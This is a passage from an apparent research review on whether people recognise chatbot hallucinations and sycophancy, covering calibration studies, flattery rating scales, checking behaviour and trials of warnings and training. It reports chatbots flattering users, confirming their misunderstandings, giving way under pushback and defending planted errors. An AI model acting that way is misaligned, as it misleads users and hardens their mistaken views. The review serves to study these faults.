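| Experiment 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

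When Fernandes and colleagues compared people who used ChatGPT with a control group who did not, both groups overestimated their scores, with no clear difference in how much. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 and estimates by 3.5, so it improved people's performance but not their judgement of it. Their first experiment had seemed to show that AI doubled the overestimation, but its comparison group was 3,543 people from an earlier study by other researchers, and those people had neither ChatGPT nor a bonus.

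Without AI, weak performers judged their own performance less accurately than strong performers did, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, according to the researchers' statistical model, the misjudgements came instead from overconfidence shared by weak and strong performers alike.

Participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the first experiment, average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, picking the one they were more confident in would find the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

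Much of participants' overestimate of their own scores may come from overestimating ChatGPT. In the first experiment, they thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts. They had expected 16.5 before starting, so working with it raised their opinion of it. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Someone who does that and overestimates ChatGPT's score by four problems will overestimate their own by about as much.

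Fernandes and colleagues also report that participants with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. In both experiments, people who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores by more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. The other two parts of the literacy scale, critical appraisal and practical application, were more weakly correlated with overestimation, and only one of those correlations was significant. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI.

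This correlation is much weaker evidence against teaching than it sounds. Technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the differences in overestimation, and participants rated their own literacy, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Self-rated understanding had almost no relation to the number of problems people solved. The simplest explanation is that people who rate their knowledge generously also rate their performance generously. Nobody in either experiment took a lesson, so the correlation doesn't show what effect a lesson would have.

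People don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their results on a six-question final test. In all five conditions, with and without AI, they scored on average 0.5 to 0.9 of a question higher than they had predicted. Correcting people's view of themselves may also distort their view of the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of 249 people solving logic problems, suggests that a tutorial revealing people's real performance may also have led them to believe wrongly that they were better than the AI.

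It therefore makes sense to ask people directly about the chatbot, question by question. Suppose Marta gives a chatbot a 90% chance of correctly naming the capital of Portugal and a 30% chance of getting her local rules on deposits right. Researchers could score each forecast by the squared gap between it and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the chatbot gets the capital right and the deposit rules wrong, her scores are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. Someone who said 60% for both would average 0.26, and someone who distrusted everything and said 10% for both would average 0.41. Lower scores are better, so people do well by knowing where chatbots fail, and general suspicion doesn't help.

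### Rating how far a reply flatters

Flattery needs a different kind of measure because there is often no right answer to compare with. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, grade replies by how far they validate the user:

- **Critical** replies question the user's perspective.
- **Neutral** replies neither support nor oppose it.
- **Affirmative** replies support it to a limited, socially appropriate extent.
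- **Sycophantic** replies side with the user and praise them.
- **Hyper-sycophantic** replies endorse the user completely and glorify them.

Yu and Rau had Gemini write replies at each level of sycophancy to conflicts at work and in private life. About 500 people rated the replies to private conflicts and another 500 rated the replies to work conflicts, using six items such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective". The items were highly consistent (alpha 0.94), and ratings of sycophancy rose with the intended level, most sharply between affirmative and sycophantic replies. Trust peaked at neutral or affirmative replies and then fell. This needn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trusted flattery more, because they compared flattery with criticism. Yu and Rau's participants also trusted criticism less than mild support.

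Yu and Rau then had ten models reply to 20 real conflicts and rate all the replies with the same items. Replies about private life scored as more sycophantic than replies about work. If people's ratings follow the same pattern, a test of only workplace examples would miss the conversations in which users encounter the most flattery.

The scale measures how flattering a reply seems, not the user's insight. A cynical user might rate every reply as flattering, and Marta might rate a very flattering one as fair because she agrees with it. One of the six items is whether the reply "aligned with my point of view", but an honest reply would also do that when the user is right. The participants also read about invented conflicts, where flattery is probably easier to see than in their own.

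But the framework could be used to test recognition. Marta could rate how flattering the replies about her quarrel were, and outsiders who had heard from both sisters could rate the same replies. If her ratings rose with the outsiders' ratings, she would be recognising flattery. If she put the replies in the right order but rated each one two points lower than the outsiders did, she would have a high threshold for calling something flattery. Yu and Rau did not try this, and the test wouldn't show whether the replies had changed her mind.

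### Watching people work

Recordings of what people do avoid self-description altogether. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them a chatbot with planted errors, which it had instructions to defend. Participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

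- In the quiz, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot recommended a wrong order. The researchers measured how much further from the experts' ranking people ended up with its help.
- In the summary, they condensed a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, and the score was the share that survived in the participant's text.
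- In the trip, they planned a visit to Copenhagen. The chatbot offered 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, and the score was again the share that survived.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. Of 154 groups, 54 passed checks on held-back data, and 18 of those were associated with unusually high or low over-reliance. The researchers identified five patterns by examining typical recordings.

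| Behaviour | Task | Heavy over-reliance | Light over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Five or six copies a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Careful scrolling through the task page at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | A return to the chatbot for each item ranked | One look at its answer, then independent ranking |
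| Editing | Summary | Quick moves to prominent parts of the page, long pastes | Small changes at precise places |
| Hesitating | Quiz | A long pause, questions to the chatbot, then acceptance | Pattern absent |

The hesitation pattern is the most interesting because these people seem to have suspected something was wrong. One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed, "and it convinced me". These participants asked sensible questions, such as whether there was air on the moon, but they asked the chatbot that had made the mistake. They might have passed a test of whether people notice errors. However, the pattern is based on only nine people, and the researchers inferred the hesitation from pauses and typing.

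The link between copying and over-reliance is partly built into the task, because anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error and doesn't edit it has kept the error. Copying would do little harm with a chatbot that was nearly always right, and might just be a sensible way to meet a 15-minute deadline. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict over-reliance from behaviour. They also compared the recordings with errors in people's work, not with a test of AI knowledge, so we don't know whether people who understand hallucination copy less.

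### Tests that reward distrust

In Liu and colleagues' summary and trip tasks, a participant who discarded everything the chatbot wrote would have got a perfect score for avoiding over-reliance. Ignoring the chatbot was also a good strategy in the quiz. Like any measure that covers only over-reliance, these scores can't distinguish the suspicious user in the earlier example from the discriminating one.

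Knowledge tests can have the same bias. The right answer to GLAT's question about the research summary is to check the original, and a person who distrusts all AI would choose it without knowing anything about hallucination. A better-designed question includes the option that a chatbot's answers are less trustworthy than internet sources because they rely on outdated information. That option should attract people who simply distrust AI.

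The bias also makes some correlations hard to interpret. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a 26-item test by Klein-Avraham and colleagues, who found that Israeli adults with more knowledge of how to evaluate AI information trusted generative AI less. Informed people may well trust it less, but the same correlation would appear if distrustful people found the right answers easier to guess.

The remedy is to mix right and wrong answers, and to score how well people tell them apart separately from how readily they accept answers in general. This takes many questions. Suppose that Marta accepts half of all wrong answers in the long run. In a test with ten wrong answers, she has about a one in nine chance of accepting fewer than three or more than seven. Ten wrong answers would be enough to compare two large groups, but not to certify one employee. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, as might be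 the case in everyday use, the test needs 100 answers to include ten wrong ones. Designers can shorten the test by making half the answers wrong, but people may notice the high error rate and become warier than they would be at home.

### Tests that go out of date

In one GLAT question, people judge whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. The expected answer seems to be "true", because the model's knowledge stops at a certain date. But chatbots can now search the web, and someone who knows this might well answer "false" and lose a point. Another GLAT question covers a method for supplying models with current data. A third is based on the premise that AI cannot diagnose rare diseases with high accuracy, which becomes less defensible as models improve. Jin and colleagues expect GLAT to need updates, mainly because students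 will learn more about AI.

On an outdated test, a lower score can reflect better knowledge. If scores fell between 2024 and 2026, people might have forgotten what they knew, or they might have learned what newer chatbots can do.

Calibration tasks also become outdated as models improve. GPT-4o solved about 68% of the LSAT problems that Fernandes and colleagues used. A user who pastes in every question and always guesses a score of 17 out of 20 would overestimate by more than three points with GPT-4o but underestimate by two with a model that solves 19, despite having learned nothing in between. Flattery tests can become outdated too. If developers remove the effusive praise but leave the softened criticism, a test full of hyper-sycophantic replies will become easy to pass and predict little about what people do.

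Test designers can slow this down by dating each question and checking its answer against current chatbots before every use. Some knowledge should stay valid for longer, for example that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of truth, or that a chatbot has been given only one side of a quarrel.

### What a sound battery would contain

No single measure covers all three layers of insight for both faults, so a battery would need at least six parts.

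| Layer | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Scored questions about where current chatbots fail | Scored questions about when they tend to side with users |
| Recognition | Right and wrong answers mixed into an ordinary task | Fair and flattering replies about the person's own problem |
| Own susceptibility | Confidence in each answer, compared with its accuracy | The person's guess at how far the chatbot changed their mind, compared with the measured change |

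Good models exist for most of the left-hand column. The right-hand column is mostly empty except for Yu and Rau's scale, which would need to be compared with outside ratings.

The last cell is the hardest to fill, because nobody knows what Marta would have thought of her sister without talking to the chatbot. Researchers can only estimate this for groups. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, flattery left people about one point surer of themselves than criticism did. If a flattered group guessed that the difference was 0.3 points, they would have underestimated it by about 0.7 points. Choices with consequences would be a better outcome measure than ratings. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) combines a ten-item version of MAILS with records of whether people donated money, made a payment or chose a particular hotel after an AI tried to persuade them.

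The recognition tasks should resemble the person's ordinary work and come without a warning to watch for errors. *Beyond AI Literacy* cites a study of robotics training in the US Navy in which a realistic work scenario revealed more about applied AI literacy than general tests did. Researchers should repeat the tasks some weeks after a lesson. They should also record what people do, to see whether someone who missed an error ever opened a source. Self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence, particularly in people whose confidence rises while their scores don't.

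*Beyond AI Literacy* also proposes that high marks in one part should not make up for failure in another. That seems right for Marta, whose excellent grasp of hallucination did not help her with her letter to the landlord. But nobody has tested whether this rule identifies risky users better than a total score, and a full battery would take longer than most employers would allow. An employer with only twenty minutes would do best to skip the questionnaire and give staff a piece of their usual work, with a chatbot whose answers are mostly right but sometimes wrong.

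## Do people notice errors and flattery in their own conversations?

Knowing about chatbot faults in general prevents harm only if it leads people to doubt the faulty answers and then check them. Most people say they check, at least when it matters, but records of their behaviour give less reason to think so.

### What people say about checking

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 adults online in December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used a chatbot, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had come across one. About half (49%) said this had not changed their trust, 20% said they had lost a little and 31% said they had lost a lot.

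Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than distrust chatbots altogether. This fits participants' descriptions of their habits, as 51% said that whether they checked answers depended, while 38% said they always checked and 11% said they never did. A quarter of participants said their checking depended on the consequences of a mistake. One trusted ChatGPT completely when it was fine to be wrong, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

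If Marta had chosen what to check by how much was at stake, she would have looked up the 21-day deadline, because it was going into a letter to her landlord. But some participants checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear to them, and that approach misses fluently worded errors like the one Marta received.

A survey also counts only the errors that people noticed. The 18% who said they had never come across a hallucination may not have been shown one, or may have believed those they saw. Some participants contradicted themselves, saying that they always checked and also that they relied on ChatGPT's summaries without checking them. Others lost trust when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Both sets of figures can be right, since someone who checks an essay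 may not check an email, but the global study suggests that people who say "it depends" leave many answers unchecked.

### Doubting, checking and relying

People may check even less when the chatbot belongs to an organisation they are dealing with, such as an airline, a hospital or their employer. They usually want to finish a task, and people in a cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found very little evidence on such systems for their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, so they drew mostly on studies of other chatbots and AI advice.

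Their review separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, successfully or not) and reliance (letting it affect one's decision). All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. We therefore can't tell from most experiments whether participants noticed anything, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may have spotted the mistake or may just dislike chatbots.

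People can doubt an answer because of something in it, such as a contradiction, or because they know that chatbots often get that kind of content wrong, as with policy terms, numbers or citations. Knowing this would have helped Marta, whose deadline looked normal. None of the reviewed studies compared riskier with safer kinds of content, so they don't show whether people become more careful with the riskier kinds.

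Legal cases show that people can miss errors that were easy to check. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing citations that an AI had invented. Those lawyers had a professional duty to check the citations, but we can't work out from such cases how many other lawyers checked theirs.

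### When a search engine is one click away

Easy access to web search might help people catch more errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

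The questions were hard because sources conflict. For example, one was which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but many websites credit Asian elephants, which did so in 2006 and became more famous. The chatbot's wrong answers were based on mistakes like this and included working links.

Participants were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Most did the same thing every time, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The other 54 visited websites for some questions, but 115 participants said afterwards that they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of the 115 may have checked selectively by asking another AI, but people's accounts of their checking seem a poor guide to what they do.

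People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The hesitant participants in Liu and colleagues' recordings also asked the chatbot further questions.

Visiting more websites didn't make participants more accurate, perhaps because a quick search often turned up the same mistake. People who tended to consult other AI tools did score higher, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so. But participants did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so people who use several tools may simply be better at such questions.

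The table shows how several traits changed the odds of a right answer. Each figure, which I converted from the study's coefficients, compares people one standard deviation apart on the trait.

| Trait | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 0.7 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 0.2 | × 2.5 |
| Familiarity with the topic | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |
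| Self-rated chatbot literacy | × 0.9 (not significant) | × 1.5 |

The first three traits changed how readily people accepted any answer, so each helped when the chatbot was right and hurt when it was wrong, or the reverse. Literacy looks more like an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since it helped when the chatbot was wrong and did no clear harm when it was right. But participants with higher literacy were no more likely to check the chatbot's answers, and they didn't agree with wrong ones significantly less often. They may have been better at picking the right option once they had rejected the chatbot's. The study also measured literacy only by asking participants, after the task, to rate how familiar they were with AI terms.

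Half the participants had a chatbot with a warm tone, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more accepting of answers in general. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining how they decided whom to believe, and four counted it against the chatbot.

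People probably check less in everyday life than they did in this experiment. Most of those who opened the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew that it was tracking them. After each question they also had to say how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot, which is a reminder that the chatbot might be wrong. But each question was worth only ten pence, so the experiment couldn't test whether people check more when the stakes are high.

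### Debugging with a chatbot that agrees

Flattery is harder to study in this way because it often contains no false statement. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a task with a measurable result. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a chatbot that corrected misunderstandings. Each program contained four planted errors, and students had 10 to 15 minutes to repair it.

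Both chatbots used another model to identify what the student had misunderstood. In one program, for instance, the trained model was overfitting, meaning it had learned the quirks of its training data. A student who thought it was underfitting might ask how to fix that. The sycophantic chatbot would tend to go along with the mistake, while the other would point it out. When students asked open questions that contained no misunderstanding, the two chatbots gave answers of similar quality.

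Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot, and 5% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) with the sycophantic one. They expressed misunderstandings and relied on the chatbot about equally often with both. Students did worse with the sycophantic chatbot because it confirmed their misunderstandings, and they then spent their time on repairs that couldn't work.

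Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting or tone, and twelve noticed none. (The 71% reported in the paper's summary as detecting no difference includes the five who noticed other differences.) Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. They felt they had improved the program less with the sycophantic one, but some blamed the way they had phrased their questions.

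The interviews were also a rare chance to see whether people who know about sycophancy in general recognise it in their own conversations. Twelve students described real chatbots that changed their answers to agree with the user. Only four of these twelve had recognised the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. A difference of one person is too small to show whether knowledge helps. But eight students who could describe sycophancy from experience had still failed to spot it in a chatbot they had just used.

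An honest chatbot can look worse to users when it corrects them. One student was sure that a program wasn't overfitting, ignored the chatbot's correct advice that it was, and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of that advice.

The experiment had only 24 participants, so the share of similar students who would notice could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. All the participants were aged 20 to 23 and attended the same university. The difference in performance is more certain because each student used both chatbots. Ordinary users may notice less often, since they rarely use a flattering and a corrective chatbot one after the other. They may also notice more often, because gushing praise is one of the clues people use, and both chatbots in the experiment had a pleasant tone.

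### Agreement feels like accuracy

People can recognise a chatbot's bias when it argues against their views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their views on issues such as gun control, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs or one instructed to challenge them. Participants rated the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Talking to the validating chatbot made participants' views more extreme and made them more certain of those views.

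Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy, validation and one-sided facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed people's attitudes. Someone who has learned to discount compliments may therefore still miss the one-sided facts that influence their views.

In 2026 Ye, Kraut and Rathje found that outside annotators recognised sycophancy that users had missed in their own conversations, a gap the researchers call sycophancy blindness. Although annotators can be wrong, because they don't know whether the user's story is true and their job is to look for flattery, they have no stake in the answer.

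Vanity need not be the whole explanation, because agreement is weaker evidence of flattery to someone who is already confident. Suppose Marta thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a flatterer that always agrees or an honest adviser that is right 80% of the time. She is 90% sure that her sister was rude. If so, she should expect the honest adviser to agree with her 74% of the time:

(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74

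When the chatbot agrees with Marta, her estimate of the probability that it is a flatterer rises only from 50% to 57%. An outsider with no opinion about the sister expects an honest adviser to agree half the time, so the outsider's estimate rises to 67%. If the chatbot agrees on five separate points of which Marta is equally sure, her estimate reaches 82% and the outsider's 97%. Both reason equally well from the same conversation, but Marta needs to see more of it before she becomes suspicious.

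Marta also has no right answer to check the chatbot's verdict against. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire designed for such cases. One component, excitement, was associated with positive impressions of the chatbot, while obsequiousness was not. Sycophancy was also linked to empathy. So people may well notice that a chatbot is being enthusiastic or understanding, and see this as a good quality.

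### Rating a chatbot without noticing its faults

Users' ratings don't reliably reveal even extreme sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right on 82% of questions, the ordinary one on 60%, the mildly sycophantic one on 45% and the strongly sycophantic one on 9%.

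The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Participants rated the strongly sycophantic version about the same as the ordinary one for trust, respect and satisfaction. The objective version averaged 3.7 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary version, and participants also found it less respectful and less satisfying.

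These ratings could mean that people didn't notice the sycophancy, or that they noticed it and didn't mind. Naveed and Fain didn't ask participants which was true. The policy questions had no right answers against which to check the chatbot's replies, and each participant used only one version, so they couldn't compare the two. The objective version may also have been rated lower because its tone was colder. In a separate study, 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of their final emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so sycophancy that goes unnoticed doesn't always do measurable harm.

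The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases on three sets of test questions, where 50% would be neutral. People used to this may consider it normal for a chatbot. The ordinary version also seldom made participants less confident in their opinion. This happened in 4% of discussions, compared with 14% with the objective version, though the evidence for differences across the four versions was borderline.

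### How some users catch it

Some users do catch chatbots flattering them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dating from July to December 2025. Users there described several ways of detecting sycophancy:

- They noticed stock praise, such as answers that opened by calling an ordinary question "Beautiful" or "Perfect".
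- They tested the chatbot with something they could judge for themselves. One person building a start-up proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.
- They put the same request to another chatbot or an older version of ChatGPT, or compared the answer with books and search results.
- They asked the same question in different ways, or pushed back on an answer, to see whether the chatbot changed its position.

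All of these except noticing praise give users something to compare the answer with, which a single flattering conversation lacks. None is fully reliable. Another chatbot may also flatter, since all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's side. A changed answer may be a result of flattery, or neither answer may have had a sound basis. The start-up test works only for people who can recognise a bad business idea.

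Many users responded by telling ChatGPT to challenge them or asking questions that didn't reveal which answer they wanted. Others switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with chatbots. One skipped the compliments and read the rest, but if Rathje and colleagues are right, that would leave the one-sided facts in place. Some people liked the validation and defended it, particularly those who were isolated or going through a crisis. By the researchers' rough count of emotional words, positive and negative reactions were about equally common.

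The Reddit analysis can't show how many people notice sycophancy. The researchers searched for posts containing words such as "flattery", and somebody who takes a chatbot's praise as an honest opinion has no reason to write such a post. People who join a forum about ChatGPT probably also know more about chatbots than most users. The researchers read the posts but not the conversations behind them, so they couldn't check whether the chatbot had flattered someone or agreed because the person was right. They also couldn't tell whether users' countermeasures worked.

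The posts show that people can recognise flattery long after it has affected them. One user was convinced that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept saying so. After learning that the chatbot tended to please people, the user lost all motivation and abandoned the project without finding out whether it was any good.

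## Does teaching about errors stop people accepting wrong answers?

Most people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment looked up either all of the chatbot's answers or none, whether they were right or wrong. A good lesson about errors should make people more selective. General warnings have mostly failed to do this. Lessons that tell people what to look for, or let them practise, have done somewhat better, but the trials are small and several used a simulated AI.

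### A four-minute text and eight puzzles

In October 2024, Puppart and Aru randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT. The teaching text also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. Students took 4.3 minutes on average to read the teaching text. Both groups then did eight maths puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger. For each puzzle, they saw a real ChatGPT answer and decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

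The first two rows of the table are the trial's results. The other rows apply the earlier formulas to those results and are only an illustration, because this calculation treats each group as if it were one person.

| | Taught (19 students) | Untaught (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
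| Threshold (c) | −0.15 | −0.51 |
| Answers misjudged if ChatGPT is right 50% of the time | 42.8% | 37.5% |
| Answers misjudged if ChatGPT is right 90% of the time | 38.0% | 22.8% |

On these figures, the lesson made students more suspicious and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But 36 students are far too few to settle the question. The increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant (p = .025), though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 33 points. The effect on accepting wrong answers is even less certain, and could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. (The paper gives p = .236 for this difference, which appears to be one-sided; the usual two-sided test gives about .47.) Researchers would need about 250 students in each group to detect a difference of 7 points reliably. So the trial doesn't show that such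 lessons fail, and the apparent fall in students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may be due to chance.

The design may also have made the lesson look worse than it was. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer then chose from four options that did not include it. Someone who declined a right answer to work it out independently therefore counted as rejecting it and could not return to it. On the other hand, the researchers excluded five students for reading the teaching text in under 30 seconds but had no such rule for the control text. This removed the least attentive readers from the taught group only, which should have favoured the lesson.

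The lesson may have taught students little that they didn't already know. They felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. They also took no longer to make their decisions. Across both groups, 19 of the 36 students accepted an answer in which ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams.

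Doubt alone did not help the students much either. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

### General warnings and calls for distrust

A one-sentence warning takes much less effort than a lesson. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar ChatGPT warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They could then change their answer after seeing feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other diagnosis. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

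Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The confidence interval is so wide that the warning could have more than halved the odds of students changing their diagnosis or more than doubled them.

The trial measured only how readily students gave way to advice. It can't show whether the warning helped them tell good advice from bad, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. The students' average weight of advice was 0.15, compared with about 0.30 in earlier research, and a warning has little room to lower acceptance among people who already ignore most of the advice. It might do more for somebody like Marta, who had no opinion about the deadline before she asked.

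Stronger wording did not help much in a simulated setting. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified images with advice they believed came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, while others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. Everyone had classified the images alone in an earlier session. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

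Before they started, both groups read that the AI was very good, that it might make some errors and that they should use its advice. One group also read that they should remain cautious, that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This cautioned group followed 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. The two groups were almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong (d′ was 1.19 with the call for caution and 1.17 without it). The cautioned group also gained slightly less from right advice.

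Participants noticed the advice getting worse and trusted it less. According to TRR 318, the research centre that ran the project, their trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved. Yet they classified images no better after the period of bad advice than before it, so trusting the advice less did not help them tell which advice to reject.

### When a warning does help

Warnings worked better in a task where people could easily see the right answer. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended only on whether the tissue had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the ten in which the cells were split 60 to 40. Participants then classified 25 more samples without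 the AI.

Vicente and Matute ran three experiments, with 175, 198 and 243 people. In experiment 1, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In experiments 2 and 3, the message said more generally that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows participants' error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Message | Errors with AI: no message | Errors with AI: message | Errors afterwards: no message | Errors afterwards: message |
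|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" (experiment 1) | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| "80% correct" (experiment 1) | 29% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| General warning (experiment 2) | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| General warning (experiment 3) | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

The messages did not make people reject good advice. In all three experiments, people classified 98% or 99% of the other samples correctly, whether or not they had seen a message. So in experiments 1 and 2, the warned participants were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

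The effect was not very reliable, though. In experiment 1, only the "20% wrong" message had a significant effect, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The general warning helped in experiment 2 but made no significant difference in experiment 3 while people were using the AI. The results of experiments 2 and 3 may not conflict, because the data from experiment 3 fit anything from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of 9.

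Vicente and Matute conclude from experiment 3 that the warning still protected people after the AI was removed. At that point, the warned group no longer made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for lasting protection is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

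Experiment 3 also shows how little it can help to know an AI's error rate. Over 80% of participants who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. They still followed about a third of its wrong advice, although they could have seen the right answer by looking carefully at the picture. People working without the AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong.

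### Twenty hours of training

Physicians with much longer training also follow bad advice. Before testing the traffic-light warnings, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They assessed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

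Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group's first-choice diagnosis was also correct less often, by 18.3 percentage points. If all the harm came from the three flawed cases, that group scored about 28 points lower for reasoning on each of them, on average.

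So wrong advice can still do serious harm after 20 hours of training, even when physicians are free to ignore it. But the trial doesn't show that the training failed, because every physician in the trial was trained. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, which would mean the training prevented about half of the harm, or they might have lost the same 14. To find out, researchers would have to give both kinds of recommendations to trained and untrained physicians and compare how many points each group lost.

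The same group's trial of 60 physicians also cannot show what effect the training had, because all of them had taken it and only their access to a language model varied. The two trials fit the simple explanation that a good model helps trained physicians and a flawed one harms them, but they don't show how much the 20 hours of training contributed to either result.

### Teaching people where a model fails

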